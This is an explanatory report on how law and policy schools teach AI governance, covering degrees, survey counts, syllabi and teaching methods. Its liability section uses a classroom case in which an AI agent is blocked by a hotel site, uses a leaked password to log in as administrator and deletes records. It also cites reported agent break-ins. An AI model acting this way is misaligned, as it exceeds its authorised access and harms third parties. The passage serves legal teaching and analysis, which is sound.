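# Teaching AI governance and policy in schools of law, public policy and international affairs

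## The schools, the degrees and the subject they teach

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include the European Union's AI Act and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. The lawyers, officials and diplomats who will write and apply such rules mostly train in law schools, schools of public policy or administration, and schools of international affairs, rather than in computing departments. All three kinds of school now offer courses on AI, though the titles often don't make clear what the courses cover.

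### What the schools train people for

Law schools train lawyers, and their main degree in the United States is the Juris Doctor (JD), which full-time students usually finish in three years after a bachelor's degree. The Association of American Law Schools, in *What is a JD?*, describes it as the first professional degree needed to practise law in the country. Graduates must still pass a state's bar examination. Most go into private practice, many work for government or in the public interest, and some join companies' legal departments, so the same JD class can include future regulators of AI companies and future lawyers for those companies.

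The Master of Laws (LLM) is for people who already have a law degree. That may be a JD or an undergraduate law degree, the latter probably from outside the United States, according to Arizona State University's *Degrees in the legal field*. Law schools also offer master's degrees for people who want to study law without becoming lawyers. Students can often finish one in a year, according to *Types of Law Programs*, a guide from LSAC, which runs the law school admission test.

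Policy schools have two standard degrees, each usually two years long. NASPAA, the association of public affairs schools, gives the usual distinction in *MPA/MPP Degrees*: the Master of Public Policy (MPP) leans towards research and evaluation, with more statistics, and the Master of Public Administration (MPA) towards management and carrying out policies. If a state buys software to screen welfare claims, an MPP graduate might measure whether it makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, while an MPA graduate might run the office that uses it. The two degrees overlap in practice. George Mason University's Schar School notes in *The Difference between the MPP and MPA Degrees* that it lists many of its courses for both.

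Schools of international affairs prepare people for work in diplomacy, defence and development, according to *What Can You Do With An International Affairs Degree?* from APSIA, the association of these schools. Their main degree is a master's, whose name varies by school. APSIA admits only schools that offer at least one master's degree with two years of coursework. At the Fletcher School of Tufts University, about a third of graduates go into the public sector, a third into companies, and a third into non-profit and multilateral organisations. Students who want to train in two of the three fields of law, public policy and international affairs can take a joint degree, such as a JD with an MPP, typically in four years instead of five.

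### The terms

The teachers of Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* prefer the word "governance" to "policy" or "ethics" because it covers professional norms and technical standards as well as statutes. Their syllabus also includes technical interventions and the design of organisations among the ways to govern AI.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now, so a legislator who wants to attach duties to frontier models needs a more stable definition.

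That is one reason law and policy students come across the term "compute", which means the computing power developers use to train or run a model. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California's legislature set a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties apply, at 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

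Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example through misuse that causes mass casualties or through loss of human control over AI. The usual example is a model that gives an attacker expert help in making a biological weapon. California's definition sets a lower threshold than the term might suggest. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

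Present-day harms include discrimination, privacy violations and wrongful automated decisions. For example, a family may lose its benefits because a program scored its claim wrongly. The description of Rutgers University–Newark's *AI, Government, and Society* starts with decisions of this kind, including who receives social benefits and which organisations get public money.

### Three subjects under one label

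Stanford Law School's single list of AI courses includes three different subjects. In a litigator's guide to AI, students learn to use AI tools in their own professional work. In a project on the federal criminal justice system's use of AI, they ask what rules should bind a government that uses AI. A third course covers the governance of AI in general, including the companies that build it. A graduate could know one of these subjects well and have no grounding in the others.

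Some AI courses teach students to use AI rather than govern it, and their titles don't always make this clear. The title is clear enough for Stanford Law School's *A Litigator's Guide to AI. Attention Is All You Need?*, in which students build their own AI workflows for developing and analysing cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Public Policy*, which the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy is offering in winter 2027, could reasonably be mistaken for a course on public policy towards AI. Its description is addressed to people who want to deploy AI tools in business or government, and it likens the knowledge they need to a driver's understanding of a car rather than a mechanic's. By the end, students should be good at spotting where AI would be useful, which is a sensible thing to teach future officials but a different skill from deciding what an AI developer must disclose.

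Columbia Law School's "Law of Artificial Intelligence", new in spring 2026, may be a similar case. Above the Law's *Biglaw Partner Primes Columbia Law Students on AI Adoption* (2026) presents it as a class about the legal profession's adoption of AI. A short news item is weak evidence of what a course teaches, though, and this one may well cover more law than the headline suggests.

The word "governance" causes confusion because it can also refer to government's own use of AI. Rutgers University–Newark's *AI Governance and Policy Certificate*, which consists of three courses worth nine credits, prepares people to manage AI systems inside public and non-profit organisations. One course covers regulation and compliance. Another, *AI for Government and Nonprofits*, covers what happens to authority, discretion and accountability once such systems become part of an agency's routine. A future welfare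 administrator, for example, needs to know who is responsible for a mistake when a caseworker who used to decide claims now signs off on a score. Someone who hopes to work on frontier models would find that most of the certificate is about other things.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* at Stanford comes closest to the third subject, but the course changed during 2025. In spring it was a two-unit survey of new measures, such as the EU's AI Act, and of how existing law on privacy, intellectual property, civil rights and national security applied to AI. By autumn it had three units, two computer scientists among its teachers and some technical assignments. The new description opens with frontier AI and experts' predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The name and course number stayed the same, so a transcript would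 not show which version a graduate took. Both versions go beyond AI developers and cover autonomous vehicles, weapons, social media and elections.

Many teachers deliberately combine using AI with governing it. Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence Law* covers liability, privacy and discrimination, and is also a practical introduction to lawyering with AI. Choi's (2024) syllabus for *AI and the Future of Law*, at the University of Southern California, explicitly divided the course between using AI in legal work and regulating it. At New York University's policy school, Kleiner's (2024) *Generative AI in the Public Sector* names both in its subtitle, "Use, Responsibility, and Regulation". The combination is reasonable, since a lawyer who has seen a model invent a precedent probably has a better feel for what a rule on reliability should demand. But these courses carry two or three credits,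 so time spent on drafting prompts leaves less for the statutes. Counting courses with "AI" in the title will therefore overstate how much AI governance the schools teach.

### Required courses, electives and work for clients

Whether a course is compulsory matters as much as its content. Every student must take the core courses to earn the degree, while electives are optional. According to The Bar Examiner, a journal about admission to the legal profession, accredited American law schools must require at least two credit hours in professional responsibility (lawyers' ethics) and at least six in experiential courses. A JD student can meet both requirements without learning anything about AI.

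An elective reaches only the students who choose it, and often not all of those. Boston University's *AI for Litigators* has 25 places in autumn 2026. At Columbia University, all 60 places in a generative AI course for students of international and public affairs were taken by 13 August 2026, before the autumn term. A full class is good evidence of demand but poor evidence that a school's graduates in general know the subject, since the students who sign up are probably the ones who were already interested. An elective is most likely to miss future officials who have never thought about AI but will later have to deal with it at work.

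Courses also differ in what students do. A seminar is a small class built around discussion, usually with a long paper at the end. In a clinic, students earn credit for supervised legal or policy work for a real client. For law schools, the American Bar Association's *Standard 304. Experiential Courses* (2025) distinguishes clinics from simulation courses, in which a teacher makes up the facts and there is no client, and from field placements, in which students work outside the school's own clinics, for instance at an agency or a firm. The Association of American Law Schools' *Glossary for Experiential Education* (2017) cites recommendations of eight to ten clinic students for each supervising teacher, so even a popular AI clinic will train few people.

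"Practicum" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In a policy school it usually means that a team of students completes a project for an outside organisation. In the law schools' glossary it means a course on one area of law that includes either fieldwork or complex simulations. A law school practicum on AI may therefore have a real client or an imaginary one, and only the course description will show which.

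Cross-listed courses can also inflate a count, because catalogues list them under the codes of several departments. In autumn 2025, Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* had a law code and five others, including computer science and communication. A search of the whole university that didn't remove duplicates would count it as six courses.

### From modelling lawyers to regulating models

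AI entered law schools as a way of studying legal thought. From 1985 to 1996 the computer scientist Edwina Rissland taught a seminar on AI and legal reasoning at Harvard Law School, according to her biography at UMass Amherst. Johnson and Shen (2021), in *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence*, count it among the earliest such courses they know of. Stanford Law School's conference biography, *Edwina Rissland*, describes it as an upper-level seminar and practicum. Rissland was a founder of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program tackles a new problem by comparing it with old ones, much as a common-law lawyer argues from precedent. The research question was how to put legal reasoning into a form that a program could use, not how to regulate the program. This older meaning of "AI and law" survives at the University of Pittsburgh's law school, where a seminar covers programs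 that try to decide whether a legal rule applies to a situation.

By 2015 the interest had moved from reasoning to prediction. That January, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito were starting a course called "Legal Analytics" at Michigan State University's law school, according to Slaw's *First Machine Learning Course for Law Students*. Machine learning is the kind of AI in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Katz and Bommarito offered review material in statistics and tutorials in the programming language R before the main modules, and warned on the course site that the class was "not for everyone". They had commercial uses in mind: sorting documents for a lawsuit, forecasting how a case would end and setting prices. Katz (2015), in *LegalAnalyticsCourse.com*, called the course a response to demand from the industry and believed it was the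 first on machine learning for law students. Students learned more about the technology than most AI law courses now require, but the aim was still better legal practice.

Many law and policy schools turned to regulation roughly when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but Stanford Law School did so earlier. Its list includes a 2018–19 project on federal agencies' use of algorithms, and the first offering it shows of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* was in spring 2021. After ChatGPT's release, this teaching grew and spread to more schools. Suffolk Law School's *Emerging AI Regulatory Frameworks* (2025) is a course on the legal risks of developing and deploying advanced AI, and Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025) announced a class on AI governance starting in spring 2026.

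ChatGPT also prompted more training in how to use AI tools. At the Harvard Kennedy School, which prepares people for public office, a course on generative AI has one unit on how the technology works, one on how to use it and one on what it means for society. The Harris School of Public Policy has an autumn 2026 course on writing memos and op-eds with ChatGPT.

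## How many schools teach AI governance

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many schools teach AI governance. The latest counts suggest that about a third of American law schools offer optional teaching on AI, and that about one in seven leading public affairs programmes has a course on AI or digital governance. No one seems to have counted schools of international affairs. The law school figure combines courses on using AI with courses on governing it, so the share that teaches governance is probably smaller, though the published counts don't show by how much.

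### The catalogue search of 2020

Johnson and Shen made the oldest and most careful count. They searched the online catalogues of 197 American law schools for courses offered between spring 2016 and the 2019–20 academic year, using the terms "artificial", "AI", "A.I.", "robot" and "technology". They read the course descriptions and kept a course if at least a third of it dealt with law and AI. They also emailed 75 of the professors to check the details. Just under half replied, and the replies led them to drop some courses and add others.

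Johnson and Shen found 115 courses at 51 schools, or 26% of the schools they searched. Only 26 schools had more than one course. Harvard had nine, and Stanford and Georgetown had eight each. The thirty highest-ranked schools accounted for 68 of the courses and the bottom hundred for 12, so at least 88 of those hundred schools had none that the search could find. Johnson and Shen point out that this gap is partly due to size, since a school with more professors can offer more courses on everything.

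Johnson and Shen count 60 overview courses, 31 on AI in legal practice, six on autonomous vehicles, five on war and national security, four each on human rights and cybersecurity, and three each on healthcare and international perspectives. These figures add up to 116, one more than their total of 115, although they write that they put no course in two categories.

The overview category is a bigger problem for counting governance courses, because it included any course with three or more distinct topics. Shen's own survey course at the University of Minnesota spent some weeks on AI tools for lawyers and others on questions such as what should happen if robots become sentient. Excluding the 31 legal practice courses leaves 85 that might have been about governing AI, but it is unknown how many were.

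Johnson and Shen think their total is too low because some schools keep their catalogues behind a password, and a keyword search misses an evidence course that spends several weeks on deepfakes if its description doesn't mention them. But the long window pushes the total up, since a school could count as teaching law and AI if it had offered a single course once, in 2016.

### Where "more than half" came from

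The best-known figure is much weaker because few schools answered the survey behind it. In June 2024 the American Bar Association (2024) announced that 55% of the law schools responding to its survey offered classes dedicated to AI. Reuters reported this as "More than half of law schools now offer classes on AI." The association had sent the survey to 200 deans, and 29 schools answered between late December 2023 and mid-February 2024. The 55% therefore represents 16 schools, or 8% of the 200.

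The legal journalist Robert Ambrogi pointed out the mistake in the Reuters line about a week after the announcement, in *Recent Reports of Law Schools’ AI Adoption Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2024). A follow-up post on LawSites set out the arithmetic.

The 8% isn't a good estimate either, because it is correct only if none of the 171 schools that didn't answer had an AI class. Thirteen schools answered no, so if all 171 had one, the true share would be about 94%. The survey alone is therefore compatible with anything from 8% to 94%. Deans with AI courses to report were probably more likely to reply, which would make 55% too high for law schools in general. The 8% is almost certainly too low, because Johnson and Shen had found courses at 26% of schools several years earlier.

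Cwik, McCormack, Perlman and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Legal Education Survey Results 2024*, called their method informal and warned that the results were "not a scientifically reliable measure" of legal education as a whole. They asked for classes focused primarily on AI, but the answers included courses on electronic discovery, blockchain and quantum technology, so some of the 16 schools may have had no AI course in the ordinary sense.

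The 2024 survey figure is still repeated despite the correction. The American Bar Association's task force on AI published its final report in December 2025, and LawSites' *ABA Task Force* (2025) relayed from it that more than half of responding schools "now" offer AI-related courses. That number comes from the earlier survey. eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI* (2025) gives it as 55% of 29 schools in 2024, and TaxProf Blog's *ABA Task Force on AI and the Legal Profession Year 2 Report* (2025) also dates the survey to that year. The task force has now handed its work to the association's Center for Innovation.

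Four months later, eDiscovery Today's *Law Schools Are Getting Serious About Offering AI Education* (2026) repeated another writer's claim that, as of 2025, over 55% of accredited law schools offered dedicated AI courses and over 90% were considering or planning curriculum changes. It again omitted the number of schools surveyed. A chart in the 2024 survey report shows 93% of respondents considering changes, so both figures very likely come from the same 29 schools.

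### Newer law school counts

After Ambrogi's first correction, April Dawson of North Carolina Central University's law school pointed him to a list that she keeps with Daniel Linna of Northwestern. Professors add their own AI and law courses to it. Ambrogi found 99 courses on the list, taught at 62 law schools, or 31% of those in the United States. Some were broader technology courses that covered AI only in part, so Johnson and Shen might have left them out.

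The list depends on which professors have heard of it. Suffolk came first with seven courses, and Dawson's own school tied for second with four. Harvard, Stanford and Georgetown, the top three in Johnson and Shen's count, don't appear, although Ambrogi knew of two AI courses at Georgetown. The 31% is best read as a minimum for AI courses of any kind. Outsiders can't easily check it because only members of the professors' group can see the course details, according to the research blog beSpacific. The group has grown since Ambrogi used the list, which then had 136 professors. Hill's *Charging Forward* puts the group at more than 300 members, though some may not teach a course on AI.

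Bloomberg Law's figure is much higher. In late 2025, 25 of 28 law schools reported having AI-focused courses, according to ABA Journal's *Law schools beef up artificial intelligence skills training*. But these schools had supplied their data to Bloomberg Law's *Law School Innovation Program*, which recognizes innovative schools, so schools with no innovations to report had little reason to take part. The courses also mostly taught skills, such as using AI for legal research and writing.

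The newest count comes from an online archive by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk's law school, who also co-wrote the bar association's survey report. The archive gathers what law schools have published about their AI policies and teaching. Legal Tech Monitor's *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026) analysed the data as they stood on 2 August 2026. Of all 196 law schools, 128 had at least one entry, 66 (34%) offered optional AI teaching (a course, certificate, clinic or lab), and 26 (13%) had some mandatory AI teaching.

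These are probably undercounts, because the archive leaves out individual syllabi and a school missing from a category may still have something that belongs there. Some counts may also be too high, since Perlman used ChatGPT to find and summarise many of the documents and hasn't checked every entry by hand. The required teaching seems to be mostly about using AI. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, for example, has added a required course in responsible AI use, and several other schools have put AI into their first-year skills classes. Students at these schools may complete the required teaching without ever reading a statute on AI.

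The 26% figure for 2020 comes from a systematic search, the 31% for 2024 from a voluntary list and the 34% for 2026 from an archive that a chatbot helped to build, so the differences between them could easily come from the methods. Actual growth was probably faster than these figures suggest. ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* describes an April 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 1,874 law students, in which only 15% said that AI was entirely missing from the curriculum. But the survey was about preparing students to use AI, so it is weak evidence about governance.

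### Public policy and international affairs

There is one count for public policy schools, *We reviewed 200 public policy masters degrees. Only one teaches AI governance*, by Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, an organisation that promotes the teaching of digital government. It looked at what it considered the top 100 public affairs master's programmes in the United States and the top 100 in Europe. One of them, at Linköping University in Sweden, had a core course that explicitly covered AI governance and ethics. Another 13 American and 14 European programmes had an elective. So up to 28 of the 200 programmes, or 14%, taught the subject in some form, and the headline is wrong to say that only one did.

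The article also states that less than 30% of the programmes have any core course on technology. By its own count, 12 programmes in the United States and 17 in Europe have one, which is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. "Less than 30%" is true but suggests a share about twice as large. Perhaps someone read 29 programmes as 29%. The article also gives two different counts of European programmes with a technology elective, 30 and 31.

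These slips matter more because outsiders can't repeat the count. Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age doesn't explain how it ranked the programmes, what it searched for or who judged the courses. Its category for electives is "AI/digital governance or ethics", so a course on government websites might qualify. The organisation also promotes its own digital government syllabus, which gives it a reason to look for a gap. Even so, it found only one core course in 200 programmes, so a few missed cases probably wouldn't change the main finding. The review seems to date from 2025, and schools may have added courses since.

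The policy review counted degree programmes and looked specifically for governance, while the law school archive counted schools and accepted almost any teaching about AI. The 14% and 34% figures therefore don't show that law schools are well ahead.

The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a professional body for policy researchers, surveyed members and non-members about AI in April and May 2026 and received 322 responses (*2026 AI Survey Results*, 2026). The questions, which appear in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, cover research on AI governance but not teaching about it. In the closest question, APPAM asked which AI-relevant skills people had taught in the past year, and 49% had taught none. The options were skills such as prompting and fact-checking, so a professor who spent a whole term teaching the EU's AI Act could truthfully have chosen "none".

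For schools of international affairs, there isn't even an equivalent of the 200-programme review. Some of them do teach AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Policy* (2026), a course at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, introduces machine learning, its uses in policy and its implications for the future of governance. But a few examples from well-known schools can't show what is typical.

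### What a sound census would record

A better count would start from a complete list of schools, cover a single academic year, and include the schools where the search found no courses. It would count each cross-listed course once and check that each course ran, because a course can stay in the catalogue for years after its teacher has left.

The most important thing to code is each course's subject. Coders should estimate how much class time the course spends on using AI in professional work, on government's own use of AI, and on rules for the companies that build and sell AI. They would need syllabi, because a hundred-word catalogue description rarely gives the proportions. If the estimates were published, readers could apply a one-third rule or a stricter one and see how much the total changes.

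The coders should also record whether students have to take the course, which can be hard to tell. Columbia's course, for example, is labelled "Policy Skills II Core", which could mean that every student takes it or that it is one of several ways to meet a requirement. Recording enrolment would help. If a school graduates 200 people a year and its only course on AI governance is an elective with 20 places a year, the course reaches at most a tenth of them. The 200-programme review and Perlman's archive separate required from optional teaching, but neither would distinguish that school from one whose elective has room for all 200.

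Coders will disagree about borderline courses. A lawyer and a computer scientist, for example, could well differ on whether a week on model evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, counts as governance. At least two people should therefore read each syllabus independently and publish how often they agreed. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), which scored AI ethics syllabi from several perspectives, starts from the view that such evaluations are never neutral.

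Surveying what schools teach is feasible. *Fueling Conversations* (2025) covered all 51 members of the iSchools group of information schools in the United States and Canada, and found that 29 offered AI courses but that few of the courses dealt with legal or social questions. AI makes much larger surveys possible. *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (Grove, 2026) describes how the education researcher Igor Chirikov used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabi from one Texas university. Those syllabi were public, but many law and policy schools don't publish theirs.

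It might be easier to ask policy schools. NASPAA's *Annual Data Report* explains that the association already collects data from its member programmes every autumn, and it could add a question about required teaching on AI governance. The Computing Research Association has added questions about separate AI degrees to its annual survey of computing departments. Its *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that 57% of the departments that answered had no such degree at bachelor's level.

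## What law school courses on AI cover

Most law school courses on AI are surveys. They usually open with a class or two on how the technology works and then cover one area of law after another. The courses differ mainly in how they divide time between lawsuits under existing law and rules written for AI.

### What fills the term

*The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Ferraro and Jaffer, 2026) sets out 13 weekly two-hour classes at George Mason University's law school. After an introduction, three classes cover intellectual property, three cover alleged harms, two cover national security and war, and four cover regulation. The page counts in the reading list add up to about 500, including 143 on intellectual property. Product liability gets about half a class and 22 pages, 19 of them from one ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about harm from a chatbot.

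Levine and Todd (2026) planned 28 shorter classes for *Artificial Intelligence*, their autumn course at the University of Houston. Four go through the EU's AI Act article by article, but they stop well before the chapter on general-purpose models, which starts at Article 51. The course has no unit on negligence or product liability. George Mason's students have one class on the Act, for which they read a European Parliament web page and two summaries by professional firms, so they learn roughly what the Act does but get little practice in reading it.

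*Artificial Intelligence, Technology, and the Law* (Stein, 2025), at the University of Florida, spends a full class on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) in medicine, pharmacy and autonomous vehicles. It covers new regulation mainly in the last class, on proposals for oversight. The table shows the three schedules in class hours.

| Topic | George Mason | Houston | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
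| Introduction to the technology | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Intellectual property | 6 | 7.5 | 2, shared with generative AI |
| Negligence and product liability | About 1 | 0 | 2 |
| US federal and state AI rules | 6 | 6.25 | Part of the last class |
| EU AI Act | 2 | 5 | No separate class |
| War and national security | 4 | About 1.25 | 2 |
| Whole course | 26 | 35 | 26 |

Texas and Santa Clara publish topics but no weekly schedule, so it is hard to tell how much time each topic gets. Texas Law's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is narrower than the other courses. After a module on the technology, it covers consumer protection, competition law and social media companies' use of AI to moderate content. Its description does not mention copyright or personal injury. Competition gets a whole module, which includes price fixing through AI tools and mergers between AI companies. George Mason,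 Houston and Florida have no separate class on competition.

Santa Clara's *AI Governance* covers how organisations, governments and international bodies oversee AI, including risk management, bias, privacy and misuse. Santa Clara Law (2026) made it part of a new specialisation in AI law, alongside *Contemporary Issues with AI*, which surveys the questions that AI raises in different areas of law. Together, the two courses cover roughly the same material as the George Mason survey in twice the time, so a student who takes only one could miss half of it.

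### Existing doctrine and new rules

Stein's course is organised mostly by doctrine, meaning existing law on subjects such as discrimination, privacy, speech and tort. Each class covers how an old rule applies to a new technology. Houston's course is organised mostly by regulatory instrument. Students go through executive orders, statutes and frameworks one at a time and learn what each requires. Suffolk Law School's course on emerging regulatory frameworks takes the same approach to American and European rules. George Mason teaches most of the doctrine first and the instruments afterwards.

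Teaching by doctrine prepares students for disputes that no AI statute covers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which students at George Mason read, a job applicant alleges that a software company's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells the tools to employers, so the court had to decide whether anti-discrimination laws written long before such software applied to the seller. Students who can work through that argument can use the same method on new products, even if legislators repeal AI-specific laws.

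A weakness of law school courses on AI is that students mostly see AI after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. Copyright owners such as newspapers can afford to sue and can often tell that a company has used their work. A person who never learns that a program rejected their application is much less likely to sue. This is probably one reason intellectual property takes up so much of these courses, and it makes the reading list a poor guide to which harms are most common or serious. Legal doctrine also offers little guidance on what a company should test or report before it releases a model.

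Courses organised by legal instrument teach students whom a law applies to, what it requires and who enforces it, which is what a client usually wants to know. But the material goes out of date quickly. Levine and Todd mark their unit on state law as subject to "wholesale revision", and their autumn 2026 reading list still includes the terms of Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in 2024. A compliance statute may also omit rules on who compensates a victim.

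Some of the best teaching material fits both approaches. George Mason and Houston each assign the Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The agency brought the case under its general consumer protection powers, without needing an AI statute. Technical standards get much less attention. Houston includes the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but George Mason's reading list contains no standards.

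### Who pays when an AI agent causes damage

Students can best see how AI strains old legal doctrine by studying liability. *Thinking Freely with Nita Farahany* describes an autumn 2025 class at Duke called "When AI Fails, Who Pays?"

A travel agency rents an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and tells it to collect hotel prices from the web every morning. When one hotel's site blocks the agent, it finds a password that the hotel left in a public file, logs in as an administrator and deletes part of the booking records. The hotel spends $40,000 restoring them and loses $200,000 in bookings. The hotel has no contract with the agency or the agent's developer.

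The facts of the classroom case are plausible. OpenAI's agents have broken into systems at the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face and into an Australian government Medicare portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. OpenAI both built and ran the agents in the Hugging Face case, whereas in the classroom case the agency and the developer can blame each other.

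The hotel's lawyer might start with claims for hacking or deliberate interference with property. Those claims generally require that someone meant to break in or interfere, and the agency only meant to collect prices. Negligence is more promising, and the class would work through it step by step.

American courts generally hold that people have a duty to take reasonable care not to damage other people's property, but they are much less willing to make anyone pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. The hotel therefore needs to show that deleting records damaged its property, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts. If it doesn't, the hotel may recover nothing, however careless the agency and the developer were.

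The instruction was ordinary, so to prove breach the hotel has to find carelessness somewhere else. It could argue that the agency should have stopped the agent from logging in to other companies' systems, or that the developer should have tested what the agent did when a site blocked it. There is little settled practice to compare either one's conduct with.

If a human employee had done this carelessly, the agency would probably have to pay even if it had supervised the employee well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence in the course of their work. But the law doesn't treat a program as a person who can be negligent. A court could extend the employer's rule by analogy, or it could treat the agent as a tool, in which case the hotel must identify a person who was careless. Precedent doesn't clearly settle which approach is right, and the choice could decide the case.

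**Causation.** The damage would not have happened without both the instruction and the agent's design. It is harder to prove that better testing would have prevented it, because the agent may behave differently when the hotel's expert reruns it. Mark Geistfeld writes in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that many tort scholars have concluded, because AI is opaque, that proving negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible. The hotel must also show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer could have disputed that in 2023, but doing so would be difficult after the break-ins of 2026.

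**Product defect.** The hotel could instead sue the developer over a defective product, which shifts the focus from people's conduct to the agent. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers this one of the most promising ways to deal with harm from AI. But courts are only starting to decide whether software is a product or a service, according to The ALI Adviser's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*.

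If the agent is a product, the class would look for a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and is hard to find when every customer uses the same model. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, the hotel would usually have to point to a reasonable alternative, such as an agent that asks for approval before it changes anything on another company's system. The developer would reply that constant requests for approval defeat the purpose of an agent. A better warning might have helped the agency, but the hotel would never have seen it.

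Suppose the hotel wins, but only for the $40,000. A jury might put 60% of the fault on the developer, 25% on the agency and 15% on the hotel for exposing its password. The hotel would then recover $34,000, with $24,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the agency. In some states it could collect the full $34,000 from either one. The contract between the agency and the developer may shift the cost between them, but it doesn't bind the hotel. Houston's students read AI companies' terms and conditions, so they would be well prepared for the contract question, but they have no tort unit to prepare them for the rest.

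If everyone was reasonably careful and nobody can show that a safer design was possible, the hotel bears the whole loss under existing doctrine, although it had no part in starting the agent. Students who dislike this result have to argue for a new rule, such as strict liability (payment without proof of fault), compulsory insurance or a duty to keep records of what agents do. Herbosch thinks targeted changes to tort law would be enough. Statutes on frontier developers would be little help to the hotel because they mostly address far larger disasters.

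### Colarusso's simulated cases

David Colarusso designed a class at Suffolk in autumn 2024 in which students argued cases instead of only discussing them. He planned ten cases, all based on real lawsuits. Five concerned copyright, and the others included cases about a fatal Tesla crash, rent-setting software and websites that make fake nude images.

Each case lasts several weeks and has two student lawyers. Colarusso first introduces the facts and the law. Each lawyer then prepares a sheet listing what each side must prove and which witnesses would help, and the two argue over their sheets with Colarusso as judge. A short trial follows, with classmates as the jury. Finally, each lawyer has ten minutes to argue an appeal before three student judges.

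Many of the disputes along the way are decided partly by rolling a die. When a lawyer asks for a ruling, the class votes on whether the opponent had the better argument, and the target is the number of yes votes plus two. Colarusso gives the lawyer who asked up to ten points for the strength of the argument, and the lawyer adds the roll of a 20-sided die. The lawyer wins the ruling if the total reaches the target. If ten classmates side with the opponent and Colarusso gives four points, the lawyer needs to roll at least an eight, which is a 65% chance. As in a real court, a good argument usually helps but can still lose.

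Students fail a simulation only if their work would have been negligent by the standard of a reasonable student. This keeps luck from deciding the grade, since a student can lose the case and still pass, or win and still fail. Defendants can never get a whole case dismissed early, because the class needs a trial. This makes sense for teaching, but it leaves out one of the most important outcomes in real litigation.

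The students also act as legislators, debating and amending bills under simplified parliamentary rules. The list of possible bills included California's 2024 proposal on frontier models and parts of the EU's AI Act. A memo to an imaginary legislator makes up 60% of the grade, and a student must suggest improvements to the bill's wording to earn top marks for usefulness. Survey courses rarely ask students to suggest such improvements, although many graduates who work for governments will have to.

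The case format limits how much the class can cover. Ten cases take up most of the term, and each student probably leads only one or two. Privacy law doesn't get its own case. The class was new in 2024 and the syllabus contains no results, so it is unknown whether its students learned more than those in an ordinary survey course.

### Exams, memos and papers

Exams are still the usual way to grade a survey course. George Mason gives a single exam, during which students may use their notes and the readings but not the internet. Houston gives a closed-book midterm worth about 25% of the grade and a three-hour closed-book final worth the rest. Texas ends with an "issue spotter", in which students read an invented story and identify the legal problems in it.

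Closed-book exams make it harder for students to hand in a chatbot's work. Levine and Todd ban AI-generated text in assessed work, partly because students who depend on it may struggle in settings that forbid it, such as the bar examination. But closed-book exams reward students for memorising rules that may change within a year, while a practising lawyer would look up the current text.

Some teachers add written work during the term. Stein's students write a reflection of 550 to 850 words each week, without help from AI, for 30% of the grade. The midterm at Texas is an investigations memo, which is closer to what a junior lawyer at an agency would write. At Stetson, students in Nathenson's *Information and Algorithmic Governance* (2026) complete a digital project and a presentation instead of a traditional paper. That course is more theoretical than the others, and its first class is about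 whether law is dead.

Duke Law's seminar *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy* requires a research paper of at least 25 pages, and students normally need to take the school's foundational AI course before the seminar or alongside it. In autumn 2024 the foundational course had an exam and group projects, according to Duke Law's *AI Law and Policy* (2024). Graded drafting seems to be rare. None of the survey courses compared here lists drafting a statute or regulation as graded work, though Open Casebook's *AI and the Law* (2024), a free online textbook, has students build a company's AI compliance plan over the semester.

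### Textbooks and teachers

The courses at George Mason and Houston and Stein's course at Florida don't use a textbook, mainly because the subject changes so quickly. Ferraro and Jaffer assign a Pentagon AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, 12 days before their first class, and warn that they will probably change the readings during the term. The available case materials change too. In 2024 Colarusso's students began studying *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, from the parties' filings. By spring 2026 George Mason's students could read the judgment for OpenAI.

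Even online books need regular editing. According to Open Casebook's *Change history*, an editor removed several laws from *AI and the Law* on one day in January 2026, including the EU's Digital Services Act and a federal statute on intimate deepfakes.

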